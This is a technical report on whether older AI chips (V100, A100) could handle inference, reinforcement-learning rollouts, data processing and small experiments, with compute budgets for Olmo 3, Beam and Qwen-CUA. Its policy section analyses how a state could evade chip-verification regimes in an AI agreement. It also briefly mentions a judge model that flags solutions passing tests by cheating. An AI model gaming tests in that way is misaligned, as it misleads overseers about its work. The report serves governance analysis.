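# Older AI chips in supporting roles: inference, reinforcement-learning rollouts and data processing

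## What are older AI chips, and which jobs could they take over?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed to do the large amount of arithmetic that neural networks require. Developers of large AI models run thousands of these chips in data centers, and the American company Nvidia is the dominant supplier. Nvidia releases a new generation every two or three years. The V100 came out in 2017, the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022, followed by the Blackwell chips and now Vera Rubin. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

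An *older accelerator* is a data-center AI chip at least two generations behind the newest. The H100 has just become one, although analysts still use it as their unit of modern hardware. The V100, four generations back, and the A100, three back, are clearer cases. Such chips stay in use long after their successors arrive. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) observes that operators keep older devices productive while adding new ones, so mixed pools of hardware persist.

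Nobody would choose V100s to train a leading model today. But building such a model also takes a lot of computing outside the big training run, and some of that work demands less of a chip. Identifying which work requires a few measures of what a chip can do.

### Speed, memory and links

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. Manufacturers give a chip's peak speed in teraFLOPS (TFLOPS), or trillions of FLOP per second, but real programs reach only a fraction of it. The peak depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the peak speed if the chip has circuits for the shorter format.

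Memory capacity is the amount of data a chip can hold in its own fast memory. A model consists of weights, the numbers it learns in training. Each weight takes two bytes when stored at 16 bits, so a model with 32 billion weights needs 64 gigabytes (GB) for its weights alone. If a model does not fit on one chip, engineers split it over several, which must then exchange intermediate results.

Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second the chip can move between that memory and its processing units. It is separate from the bandwidth of the links between chips. Nvidia's fast link, NVLink, connects chips in the same server or rack, and a slower network connects the servers.

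Which of these measures matters most depends on the job. Inference means running a model to get output rather than training it. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes its two phases. In *prefill*, the chip reads the whole input at once, processing all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in parallel, much as in training. Its arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In *decode*, it writes the output one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. At every step, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again, along with the key-value cache, a growing store of data about the text so far. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a chip processing a single sequence uses each loaded weight only once before the next step, and its arithmetic units sit idle.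 Memory bandwidth is then the limit. Batching many sequences together helps because the chip can read the weights once for all of them, though it still has to read a separate cache for each.

Since the two phases strain different parts of a chip, they can run on different machines. *LaMoSys3.5D* (2025), a paper on stacked chip designs, cites an earlier system, Splitwise, that paired newer H100s with older A100s for this reason.

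### From raw text to a finished model

Commercial developers disclose little about how they divide their computing. The best documented case is Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), covers every stage from the data onwards, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) adds the chip-hours and energy. These models are far smaller than frontier models, so they are a better guide to the kinds of work involved than to how much computing each kind takes at the frontier.

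Developers first prepare the training data by collecting text, mostly from the web, stripping out page clutter, removing duplicates and discarding what looks useless. Ordinary processors can do much of this. AI chips are used when a small model scores each document for quality, or when a larger one writes or rewrites training text, called *synthetic data*. Scoring a document is mostly prefill, and writing one is mostly decode. In both cases each document can be processed independently, so a thousand machines could share the job and exchange only files.

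Pretraining is the opposite case. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the program measures the error and uses it to calculate a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each weight. Thousands of chips do this at once on different passages and must combine their gradients before they update the weights. For a model with 32 billion weights, one set of gradients at 16 bits takes up another 64 GB, and the chips must exchange gradients at every update. A very large model must also be split among chips, which adds traffic within each step. This stage is called the *main run*, and it took about 1.05 million H100-hours for the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3.

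The Olmo team then trained the model on more carefully chosen text, a stage called mid-training, and extended it to longer documents. After that came supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, and preference optimization, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The chips' work in these stages is much like pretraining on less data, since they still have to compute gradients and combine them. But the examples and answer pairs have to be written first, often by a model.

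In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem or a programming task. Each recorded attempt is a *rollout*. A program scores the rollout, for instance by checking the answer. A separate group of chips, the *trainer*, uses the scored rollouts to compute new weights and sends them to the chips that generate the next rollouts. Li and colleagues describe a coding task in which the model submits a solution to a sealed test environment, gets the errors back and revises the solution. Attempts at the same task can differ tenfold in length, and nobody knows in advance which will be long.

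Most of the work in a rollout is decode. *HetRL* (He, Zhang and colleagues), which presents a system for spreading reinforcement learning over mixed hardware, likewise describes memory as the limit on generating rollouts, and arithmetic and traffic between servers as the limits on training. It lists underused previous-generation chips as one resource the system could use. Olmo 3's reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per rollout on average, and the trainer's chips spent about 75% of the time idle, waiting for rollouts.

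The rollout chips and the trainer also send each other very different amounts of data. A rollout of 10,000 tokens takes up some tens of kilobytes. The trainer sends back the full set of new weights, which is 64 GB for a model of Olmo's size, but it needs to do so only when the rollout chips switch to a new version of the model, not at every decoding step. If the rollout chips are slow to finish or to receive new weights, the trainer learns from attempts by an outdated model. Engineers call this *staleness* and measure it as the number of weight updates since the model generated the rollout.

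Developers evaluate successive versions of the model throughout its development by scoring their answers to test questions. The Olmo team built a suite of tests, OlmoBaseEval, to make these comparisons with little compute while the base model was still under development. Evaluation is also inference, and the model can answer each question independently of the others.

Data generation, filtering, rollouts and evaluation make up the *supporting work*, which is computing that the project needs but that can run separately from the main run and the trainer. Trial runs and failed experiments, which took most of the chip-hours for Olmo, are harder to classify because many of them are themselves training runs.

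### The chips side by side

The figures below come from Nvidia's data sheets for the V100 (Nvidia, 2019) and A100 (Nvidia, 2021) and its current product pages for the H100 and Rubin. They are for the versions with the fast NVLink connection. All speeds are "dense", meaning that the chip performs every multiplication. The H100 page lists 1,979 TFLOPS, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the multiplications because the weights there are zero. Ordinary training can't skip them, so the comparable figure is half that.

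| Chip | Year | Peak 16-bit speed (TFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | NVLink bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 16 or 32 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 40 or 80 | 1.6 or 2.0 | 0.6 |
| H100 | 2022 | about 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 0.9 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 288 | 19.2 | 3.0 |

Analysts often convert a mixed stock of chips into *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s that would have the same peak computing speed. A V100 counts for about 0.13 of an H100, an A100 for about 0.32 and a Rubin chip for about 4. Nvidia now ships more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month, or about 72,000 chips, according to the Korean report *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). Matching the peak 16-bit speed of one month's shipments would take about 2.3 million V100s.

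H100-equivalents, however, measure only arithmetic speed. An older chip's *exchange rate* is the fraction of a modern chip's output that it delivers on a particular job. The larger A100 has less than a third of the H100's arithmetic speed but about three fifths of its memory bandwidth, which is one reason to expect a better exchange rate at decode than at training.

Older chips are a poor substitute for newer ones in frontier pretraining for several reasons that compound, most plainly that they are slower. A thousand H100s would need about 44 days for the 1.05 million chip-hours of Olmo 3's larger pretraining run. A thousand V100s would need almost a year if they reached the same fraction of their peak speed, and Olmo 3 is a small model by current standards. Electricity costs also rise, because matching one H100's peak speed takes eight V100s, which together draw up to 2,400 watts, compared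 with 700 for the H100.

Memory is the next obstacle. Nvidia bases its projection of Rubin's training performance on a model with ten trillion weights, trained on 100 trillion tokens in one month. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight, because it stores gradients and running averages as well as the weights, though some methods need less. At 16 bytes per weight, the model would take up 160 terabytes. That would fill 5,000 of the larger V100s before any computation began, but only about 560 Rubin chips, or eight racks.

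Those 5,000 V100s would also be poorly connected. NVLink joins eight of them in a typical server and sixteen in a larger one, so they would form several hundred groups and have to send gradients and intermediate results over the slower network between servers. A Rubin rack joins 72 chips, each with ten times the V100's link bandwidth.

Number formats widen the gap further than the table's 16-bit column suggests. Slides from ALCF (2021), the supercomputing facility at Argonne National Laboratory, list only one format, FP16, for the V100's tensor cores, the circuits that do most neural-network arithmetic. The A100 added several others, including BF16, which also uses 16 bits but covers a far wider range of magnitudes, avoiding much of the trouble with numbers that overflow or vanish during a long run. The H100 added FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Nvidia rates Rubin at 35,000 TFLOPS for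 training in a 4-bit format, which is 280 times the V100's 16-bit speed, compared with 32 times if both chips use 16 bits, as in the table. Real training runs mix formats, so 280 is an upper limit, but newer software is increasingly written for formats that the old chips lack.

### Why uncounted chips matter to an agreement

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would want to check on each other, and the chips are the most tangible thing to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this could work. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers such an agreement necessary to prevent human extinction. Each state would first declare its AI chips, and inspectors would visit the data centers, count the chips and install cameras so that none could be removed unnoticed.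 New chips would be registered as they left the factory, which is feasible because very few companies can make them. Inspectors would then check how the registered chips are used. A data center might log its jobs and let a verifier rerun a sample on hardware that both sides trust. Or the parties might restrict the connections between chips, for example by giving 128 chips fast links to each other but an outside link that can carry only text, not the gradients of a large distributed training run. The data center would have to show that it has too few unexplained chip-hours left for a violation.

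Older chips are hard to fit into this scheme. The V100s and most of the A100s left the factory before anyone kept such a register, and some have presumably changed hands since, so the count depends heavily on what states declare and what inspectors can reconstruct from sales records. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on large pretraining runs, but allow that agreements may later have to address inference or post-training, the stages after the base model. A limit on outside connections that permits ordinary inference would also permit a good deal of supporting work. Any agreement also has to set a threshold below which a chip does not count as AI hardware. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version of the same work, predicts that states will have to move that threshold as algorithms improve.

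Suppose a *cheating state* (a party that secretly breaks the agreement) has many V100s and A100s that no inspector has counted. It could try to train a frontier model on them alone, but the table shows that this is unpromising. It could instead use them for the supporting work and reserve its modern chips for the main run and the trainer. The hypothesis to test is that older chips are valuable because they free modern chips, and that their combined peak speed is therefore a poor measure of the danger.

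The hypothesis holds only if a substantial part of the project's computing can move to older chips, and if it doesn't take too many of them to replace each modern chip. The state must also have modern chips to free up, and be able to use them for forbidden training without inspectors noticing. If inspectors effectively monitor all of its modern chips, the state gains little by moving rollouts to older ones.

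Olmo 3, which was developed openly, shows that at least part of this division of labor works in practice. Its developers trained on H100s but generated synthetic data on the Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee, which uses AMD's MI250X, a chip from 2021. Morrison and colleagues estimate that this work took about 4.9 million chip-hours, counting each MI250X as two chips because it contains two processors, and they warn that these hours are not comparable with H100-hours. Frontier also helped filter out reinforcement-learning tasks that the model already solved too often to learn from. The rollouts used for training stayed on the H100 cluster, so the case supports the hypothesis for data generation and filtering but doesn't test it for rollouts, the job that kept Olmo's trainer waiting.

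## How much of the computing lies outside the main run?

Moving supporting work to older chips frees a lot of modern hardware only if that work is a large part of the total. Most developers keep the total secret, and the best outside estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the cost of training the models they released. Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% at its competitor Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released.

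### Where the spending estimates come from

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. OpenAI's total of about $5 billion is an earlier Epoch estimate.

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the FLOP used to train each released model. They divided the FLOP by the speed a chip reaches in practice to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price. They assumed the companies used Nvidia's H800, which has the H100's peak speed but slower links between chips, running at 15% to 35% of its peak in pretraining and renting for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% of peak, for example, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1.1 million chip-hours, or $2.2 million at $2 an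 hour. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random values from such ranges, and matched each year's spending to the models released a quarter later.

The error bars are wide. The largest uncertainty at MiniMax is the training cost of its video model Hailuo 02, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's video models, final runs' share of its spending drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. The article also gives two different ranges for how well chips are used in reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% of peak in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix, so that part of the estimate is especially uncertain. Z.ai's disclosed total leaves out servers that the company owns. To make up most of the spending, final runs would have to cost more than twice the estimate at MiniMax and at least four times the estimate at Z.ai and OpenAI,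 so the finding that they account for less than half is safest for Z.ai and OpenAI.

"Final run" here covers post-training as well as pretraining, so the 9.6% includes the rollouts for a released model. The main run alone accounts for a smaller share.

Spending also differs from FLOP, because research uses chips less efficiently than final runs do. Experiments fail, wait for one another and need debugging. If OpenAI's research achieved half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs would account for 17.5% of the FLOP instead of 9.6%. But occupied chip time is a better measure than FLOP for judging what older chips could free, because a modern chip left idle while a researcher fixes a bug is still unavailable to the main run.

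A cheating state might need less exploration than OpenAI did. Denain and Wu point out that companies behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work and train on text that leading models wrote. MiniMax fits this account, since it spent a larger share on final runs and, according to Anthropic, extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's model. Z.ai fits it less well, and three companies are too few to settle the matter. Still, a state that could copy a known method would have less experimental work to move, so OpenAI's proportions may overstate what it would gain.

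### A budget for one model

These estimates cover 2024 and 2025. Chip-hours can be counted stage by stage for a more recent model, Beam, which its developer, Reflection, describes in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its weights for each token (23.4 billion of 501.3 billion). It is large but somewhat behind the best open models.

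Training takes about six FLOP per active weight per token. The forward pass needs one multiplication and one addition, and computing the gradients takes about twice as much again. Beam's pretraining covered 23.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Reflection used 6,144 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300s and rates each at 2,250 TFLOPS. The run achieved 21% of that speed when running smoothly but averaged 18%, because it was interrupted 103 times and took most of an hour to return to full speed each time. At 18%, the calculation gives 2.3 million chip-hours.

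The actual run took longer, at 21.9 days. Other uses of the cluster took up 1.7 of those days, so pretraining occupied the chips for about 3.0 million hours. Most of the difference is time lost to restarts and repeated work.

Reinforcement learning for the version of Beam that specializes in reasoning and tool use took about four weeks on up to roughly 10,500 GB300s. At its peak configured capacity, the system had 8,576 chips for inference and 1,920 for the trainer. Reflection doesn't give the chip-hours, but running at that peak for all 28 days would have used 7.1 million, including 5.8 million for inference.

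| Stage | GB300-hours (millions) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.0 | 6,144 chips for 20.2 days |
| Mid-training | about 0.2 | Calculated from tokens, utilization and lost time |
| Reinforcement learning: trainer | up to 1.3 | 1,920 chips for 28 days |
| Reinforcement learning: rollouts | up to 5.8 | 8,576 chips for 28 days |

On these figures, rollouts took more than half the chip time, nearly twice as much as pretraining. If the average was half the peak, rollouts took a little over 40%, about the same as pretraining. Either way, reinforcement learning had grown beyond a small addition to the main run.

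The table leaves out a good deal of the project's computing. Reflection trained a second version of the model for conversation and safety, then merged the two. A separate judge model checked whether solutions that passed their automatic tests had passed by cheating. The report gives no chip-hours for the judge, for evaluation, for preparing the data or for the experiments before pretraining. Since much of this missing work is supporting work, the table probably understates the share of computing outside the main run and the trainer.

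It also doesn't show how many FLOP the rollouts took. Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes about a third of the arithmetic of training on the same token, and it usually uses a smaller fraction of the chip's peak speed. Rollouts would therefore be a smaller share of the computing if measured in FLOP rather than chip-hours.

### Why the share of rollouts varies

Beam had 4.5 inference chips for every trainer chip at the peak, and the ratio ranged from 3.9 to 5.4 during the campaign. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), by the Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, reports an even split for a model that operates a computer by looking at screenshots and sending mouse and keyboard commands. Its developers used 512 Nvidia H200s for reinforcement learning, half for rollouts and half for the trainer. A full run took five days, or about 61,440 chip-hours.

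The task is a more likely reason for the gap than model size, since Qwen-CUA, with 397 billion weights (17 billion active), is not far from Beam in size. At each turn Qwen-CUA takes in new screenshots but may write at most 2,048 tokens, and on one set of desktop tasks it averaged only about 250. The trainer does a lot of work for each token written, because it has to process all of that history, up to 144,000 tokens at a time. It also cuts long attempts into overlapping slices, so it processes some material more than once. In mathematics or programming, a model may write tens of thousands of tokens in response to a short question, so generation takes a larger share of the computing.

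Engineers also choose the split to suit the workload. Reflection started more rollouts when its trainer was running short of them and fewer when they piled up. It also resized the trainer, using five configurations during the campaign. The balance was less even for Olmo 3, whose trainer was idle about 75% of the time, so chip counts are only a rough guide to how much work each side does.

Other published figures measure time instead of chips. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that rollouts take about 80% of the time in each iteration, and *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites one of more than 90%. These figures apply mainly to synchronous systems, in which training waits for a whole batch of rollouts to finish. Much of the rollout time goes to waiting for the longest answers. When a model answered mathematics questions in a test reported in *APRIL*,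 more than half of the answers ended within a few thousand tokens, but a few ran almost to the limit of 32,768, so chips that had finished the short answers sat idle.

Zhou and colleagues reduced the waiting by starting 512 rollouts, stopping when 256 had finished and resuming the unfinished ones in the next round. This raised the number of tokens generated per second by 8% to 44%, depending on the model and the training method. If rollouts took 90% of a job's time, even a 44% increase would only reduce their share to 86%.

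Between half and nine tenths of the chip time in reinforcement learning therefore goes to rollouts, including time spent waiting for them. Beam is the best guide of the three for a large campaign. It used at least tens of times as many chip-hours as Qwen-CUA, and its inference and training chips worked in parallel, so the split gives some indication of the capacity each side needed. These figures are for rollouts generated on modern chips and don't show whether older chips could keep up with the trainer.

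### Sorting the work

Pretraining has to stay on modern hardware, for the reasons given earlier. So do mid-training, which updates the whole model in the same way, and the reinforcement-learning trainer. A saved copy of Beam's full state took up 7.7 terabytes during pretraining and 14.5 terabytes during reinforcement learning. Pretraining, mid-training and the trainer account for at most 4.5 million of Beam's 10 million chip-hours in the table.

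Rollouts, synthetic data generation, document scoring, evaluation and the judge can all be moved to other chips. Reflection ran its judge as a separate service whose weights stayed fixed during training. It also converted PDF documents into text on a range of hardware, including H100s, H200s and RTX Pro 6000s (a workstation and server chip), with each server processing its own slice of the collection. Reflection has therefore already given supporting work to chips other than those of its main run, although none of these three is as old as the A100.

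Some inference can only partly be moved to older chips because it produces so much data. To merge the two specialized versions of Beam, Reflection had a third model, the student, write its own answers. The two versions acted as teachers and supplied their own probabilities for every possible next token. For each token, they sent 5,120 numbers from which the trainer could calculate the probabilities, rather than the full set of about 152,000. At 16 bits each, the 5,120 numbers take up about 10 kilobytes, so an answer of 100,000 tokens comes with a gigabyte of data, compared with less than a megabyte for the text alone. Teachers could run on older chips, but they would need a much better connection to the trainer than a rollout machine does.

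### Which experiments fit older chips?

Exploration is the largest part of spending at all three companies Denain and Wu studied. Failed and trial runs took most of Olmo's chip-hours. Many of these experiments are small training runs. They need gradients, like the main run, but a small enough model can train on one or a few servers.

Beam's developers tested each proposed change on every rung of what they call a scaling ladder, a series of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active weights. They then measured the change's *compute efficiency*, which is the amount of computing the unchanged recipe would need to reach the same error, divided by the amount the changed recipe used. A value above 1 is an improvement, though Reflection disregarded differences of less than 5% as noise. The classifier Reflection developed for choosing web pages scored 1.35 against a widely used alternative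 when tested on general web text.

Such a comparison doesn't require a fast chip. Both versions would run slowly on V100s, but the ratio between them should be about the same as on newer hardware. Reflection used clusters of several hardware generations for its experiments, though it doesn't say which generations.

The table below estimates roughly how large a model an older cluster could test. It assumes that the chips reach 20% of their peak speed, that training takes 16 bytes of memory per weight, and that the small models resemble Beam in having about 21 total weights per active weight and training on about 1,000 tokens per active weight. Reflection doesn't give these two ratios for its smaller models. But keeping the number of tokens per weight constant would mean the main run used about 6,000 times as much computing as the smallest experiment, which agrees with Reflection's statement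 that the recipe scaled predictably over four orders of magnitude of computing.

| Active weights | FLOP relative to Beam's pretraining | Memory for training state | V100-hours | A100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.05% | 170 GB | 17,000 | 7,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.2% | 340 GB | 68,000 | 27,000 |
| 6 billion | 7% | 2,100 GB | 2.4 million | 1.0 million |

A server with eight 32 GB V100s has 256 GB of memory, and one with eight 80 GB A100s has 640 GB. The smallest of these models would fit on one server of either kind, and the next smallest would need two V100 servers or one A100 server. With 256 chips, that experiment would take 11 days on V100s or between four and five days on A100s, which is slow but tolerable when many experiments run side by side.

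The case for older chips is much weaker at 6 billion active weights. The model would need at least nine V100 servers or four A100 servers, which would add traffic between them. A run would take about 100 days on a thousand V100s and about 40 days on a thousand A100s. A developer with a large stock of A100s could do a few such runs, but the results would arrive too late to guide the next experiment. For V100s, the practical limit for a model like Beam is probably around a billion active weights.

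The limit depends on the design. A model that uses all its weights for every token needs far less memory than one with the same number of active weights that uses only some of its weights at a time, so a 7-billion-weight model of this kind would take up 112 GB and fit on a V100 server. Experiments with fewer tokens per weight would take proportionally less time. There is also a lower limit. Reflection learned little from models with fewer than half a billion active weights, so moving only the smallest runs would shift little useful work.

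Another constraint, besides size, is that some results change with scale. When Reflection tested how selective to be about web text, the smallest models did best on the top three of twenty quality tiers and the largest on the top six. Extrapolating from this trend, it chose the top nine for Beam. A developer with only the small experiments would have chosen far fewer tiers. Scale also affected the results of safety training, where enlarging the model from 100 billion to 501 billion weights, with the same data and method, cut unnecessary refusals by almost half. Someone has to run these larger tests, and they belong on modern chips.

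Other experiments must use the same hardware as the main run because they test that hardware. Before a large run, Reflection started the final software and settings on fewer chips to check the speed, memory use and error. Passing such a test on A100s would prove very little about a cluster of GB300s. Tuning the traffic between racks and trying out number formats that the older chips lack also require the main run's hardware.

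The choice of chip can affect the model's design. Earlier versions of Beam processed text in blocks of 256 numbers inside each attention unit, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. When Reflection moved to Blackwell chips, it found that the fast software for this step gave wrong results at that size, a problem that experiments on older chips would not have revealed. It switched to 128, which worked and caused no loss of quality.

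Besides speed and memory, A100s have the advantage over V100s in experiments with the training recipe that they support BF16, the number format Beam mainly trained in. The V100's tensor cores do not. If a run became unstable on V100s, researchers could not easily tell whether the new recipe or the number format was the cause. This is less of a problem when comparing two sets of training data, because the number format would affect both runs in much the same way.

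Moving between generations of chips takes some checking even when the formats match. Reflection treated a change of cluster like any other change to the recipe. It repeated the scaling ladder to confirm that the results held, and compared the error of the old and new systems step by step. It also generated the models' random starting weights on ordinary processors, because different generations of AI chips can produce different random numbers from the same seed. These precautions add to the cost, but a developer only has to take them once for each type of hardware.

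Data comparisons on models of up to about a billion active weights could probably move to either chip, and those on somewhat larger models to A100s. Full-scale rehearsals and work on new number formats cannot move. Older chips could run many of the experiments between these extremes, but with a greater risk that the results fail to hold for the final model.

The share of a research budget that falls into each group is unknown. Denain and Wu do not divide the money outside final runs between experiments and other uses, and neither the *Beam Model Technical Report* nor *Qwen-CUA* gives the chip-hours used for experiments of each size. This gap matters more than the uncertainty about Beam's rollouts. If a developer uses 10% of its chip time for final runs, moving three quarters of the remaining work instead of one quarter would move an additional 45% of its total chip time. Moving rollouts that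 take nearly 60% of the final runs, instead of 40%, would add less than 2% of the total.

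## Why do older chips lose less ground at inference than at training?

An older chip usually compares better with a newer one at decode than its arithmetic speed suggests, because decode depends mainly on memory bandwidth. Between 2017 and 2022, Nvidia raised arithmetic speed much faster than bandwidth. An H100 does 16-bit arithmetic eight times as fast as a V100 but reads its memory less than four times as fast.

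### Deriving the exchange rate

A chip can read from memory and do arithmetic at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long a decoding step takes. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, starts from this estimate:

step time ≈ the larger of (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (FLOP ÷ peak speed)

Suppose a model has N weights and uses all of them for every token. In a step that adds one token to each of B sequences, the chip reads 2N bytes of weights at 16 bits per weight. It does two FLOP per weight for each token, or 2N × B FLOP in total. That is B FLOP per byte, regardless of the model's size.

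Every chip also has its own ratio of arithmetic to memory reads. A V100 can do 125 trillion FLOP in the time it takes to read 0.9 trillion bytes, or 139 FLOP per byte. Memory therefore limits its speed until the batch reaches 139 sequences, the chip's *crossover*, and arithmetic limits it beyond that. An A100 processing a single sequence is so far below its own crossover that it would be idle 99.4% of the time, according to a worked example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

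The exchange rate between two chips is the ratio of their bandwidths if both are below their crossovers, and the ratio of their speeds if both are above.

| Chip | Crossover batch | Speed (H100 = 1) | Bandwidth (H100 = 1) | Speed (Rubin = 1) | Bandwidth (Rubin = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 139 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.031 | 0.047 |
| A100 (80 GB) | 153 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.078 | 0.11 |
| H100 | 295 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
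| GB300 | 281 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Rubin | 208 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 1 | 1 |

The GB300 row combines Reflection's rating of the chip's speed with the bandwidth on Nvidia's product page, which comes to 8 TB/s per chip. The crossover also differs between versions of the same chip. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) puts it at 214 for the H100 NVL, which has slower arithmetic and faster memory than the version in the table.

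Relative to an H100, both older chips are worth about twice as much at decode as their H100-equivalents imply. The advantage is smaller against the newest hardware, because Nvidia has since increased memory bandwidth faster than arithmetic speed. The H200 kept the H100's arithmetic speed but raised bandwidth to 4.8 TB/s, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes as an upgrade aimed at decode. From the H100 to Rubin, bandwidth grew by a factor of 5.7 and 16-bit speed by a factor of 4.

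It takes 32 V100s to match one Rubin chip's 16-bit speed and 21 to match its memory bandwidth, using the 19.2 TB/s on Nvidia's page. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives the bandwidth as 22 TB/s, which would raise the 21 to 24. Even so, the gap in training is much wider because of the newer number formats.

### An 8-billion-weight model on each chip

*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) gives the size of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, as 16.06 GB at 16 bits. A V100 takes 17.8 milliseconds to read that much data, which it has to do for each token, so it can generate a single sequence at no more than 56 tokens per second. The limit is 127 for an A100, 209 for an H100 and about 1,200 for Rubin.

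Batching raises the total, but each sequence adds its own key-value cache, which takes about 131 kilobytes per token in this model. At 10,000 tokens, roughly the average length of Olmo 3's rollouts, one sequence's cache is 1.3 GB. In the next table, each chip holds as many sequences of this length as fit beside the weights, with no memory set aside for anything else.

| Chip | Ceiling for one sequence (tokens/s) | Sequences of 10,000 tokens that fit | Ceiling for the whole batch (tokens/s) |
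|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (32 GB) | 56 | 12 | 340 |
| A100 (80 GB) | 127 | 48 | 1,240 |
| H100 (80 GB) | 209 | 48 | 2,040 |
| Rubin (288 GB) | 1,200 | 207 | 13,800 |

The A100 keeps its exchange rate of 0.61 against the H100 because both have 80 GB. The V100's rate falls from 0.27 to 0.17 because it has room for only 12 caches, so weights make up half of what it reads at each step, compared with a fifth on the H100. Against Rubin, the V100's rate is only 0.025, lower than its ratio of 0.031 on 16-bit arithmetic. The V100's memory capacity therefore matters as much as its bandwidth, and the 16 GB version has almost no room left after loading this model.

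Splitting the model over two V100s recovers most of the loss. The pair stores only one copy of the weights, which leaves room for 36 sequences instead of 24. If the link between them added no delay, each V100 would produce about 510 tokens per second, or 0.25 of an H100's output. An operator can therefore ease the memory limit by accepting more traffic over the link, up to a point.

### Large batches and long inputs

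Above a batch size of 139, larger batches no longer raise the V100's throughput on the weights, while the H100's keeps rising until 295. Counting only the weights, the V100's exchange rate falls to 0.19 at a batch size of 200 and to 0.13 at 295, then stays at 0.13 for larger batches.

For the 8-billion-weight model, though, a 32 GB V100 usually runs out of memory before it reaches a batch of 139. The 16 GB left after loading the weights can hold 139 caches only if each is shorter than about 900 tokens. The limit on batch size therefore matters for jobs with short texts, such as writing brief labels, and much less for long chains of reasoning. Long contexts also keep the work limited by bandwidth, since a larger batch brings more caches to read. Li and colleagues report that decode is fastest for large batches of short sequences and plateaus as sequences finish and the remaining ones grow.

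Prefill, by contrast, is limited by arithmetic. When a chip processes a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it uses each weight 1,000 times each time it loads that weight from memory, which is far above every crossover in the table. The exchange rate is therefore the ratio of arithmetic speeds, which is 0.13 for the V100 and 0.32 for the A100. The same applies when a model scores a finished text, as it does in some reinforcement-learning methods. He and colleagues classify this scoring as limited by arithmetic.

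Prefill can make up a large share of the tokens in rollouts. A model that uses tools submits its growing history repeatedly. Reflection's system found over 94% of this input in its caches, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* states that new input tokens still outnumbered generated ones through much of the campaign.

Prefill, the reading of input tokens, usually takes less time than writing output. With the 8-billion-weight model, a V100 could read about 7,800 input tokens per second at peak speed, but write only 340 per second at long context. If it read and wrote equal numbers of tokens, prefill would take about 4% of the time, or 8% if the chip reached only half its peak speed. At peak speed, prefill would take half the time only if there were more than twenty new input tokens for every token written. Rollouts rarely have that ratio, but document scoring does, so a V100 is a poorer substitute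 there.

### What chips achieve in practice

All of these figures are upper limits. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) provides a good test of them because it measures an A100 running Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model whose cache uses about four times as much memory per token. The limits calculated below assume 16-bit weights and the 80 GB A100, because the longest test would not fit on the 40 GB version.

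| Sequences in the batch | Tokens per sequence by the end | Measured (tokens/s) | Calculated limit (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | short | 84 | about 150 |
| 32 | 200 | 2,144 | about 3,900 |
| 32 | 3,200 | 553 | about 970 |

The A100 reached 55% to 57% of the limit in every case, even though the speeds differed by a factor of 25. The formula therefore predicts how output changes with batch size and context, but a realistic estimate of a cluster's output is roughly half the formula's result.

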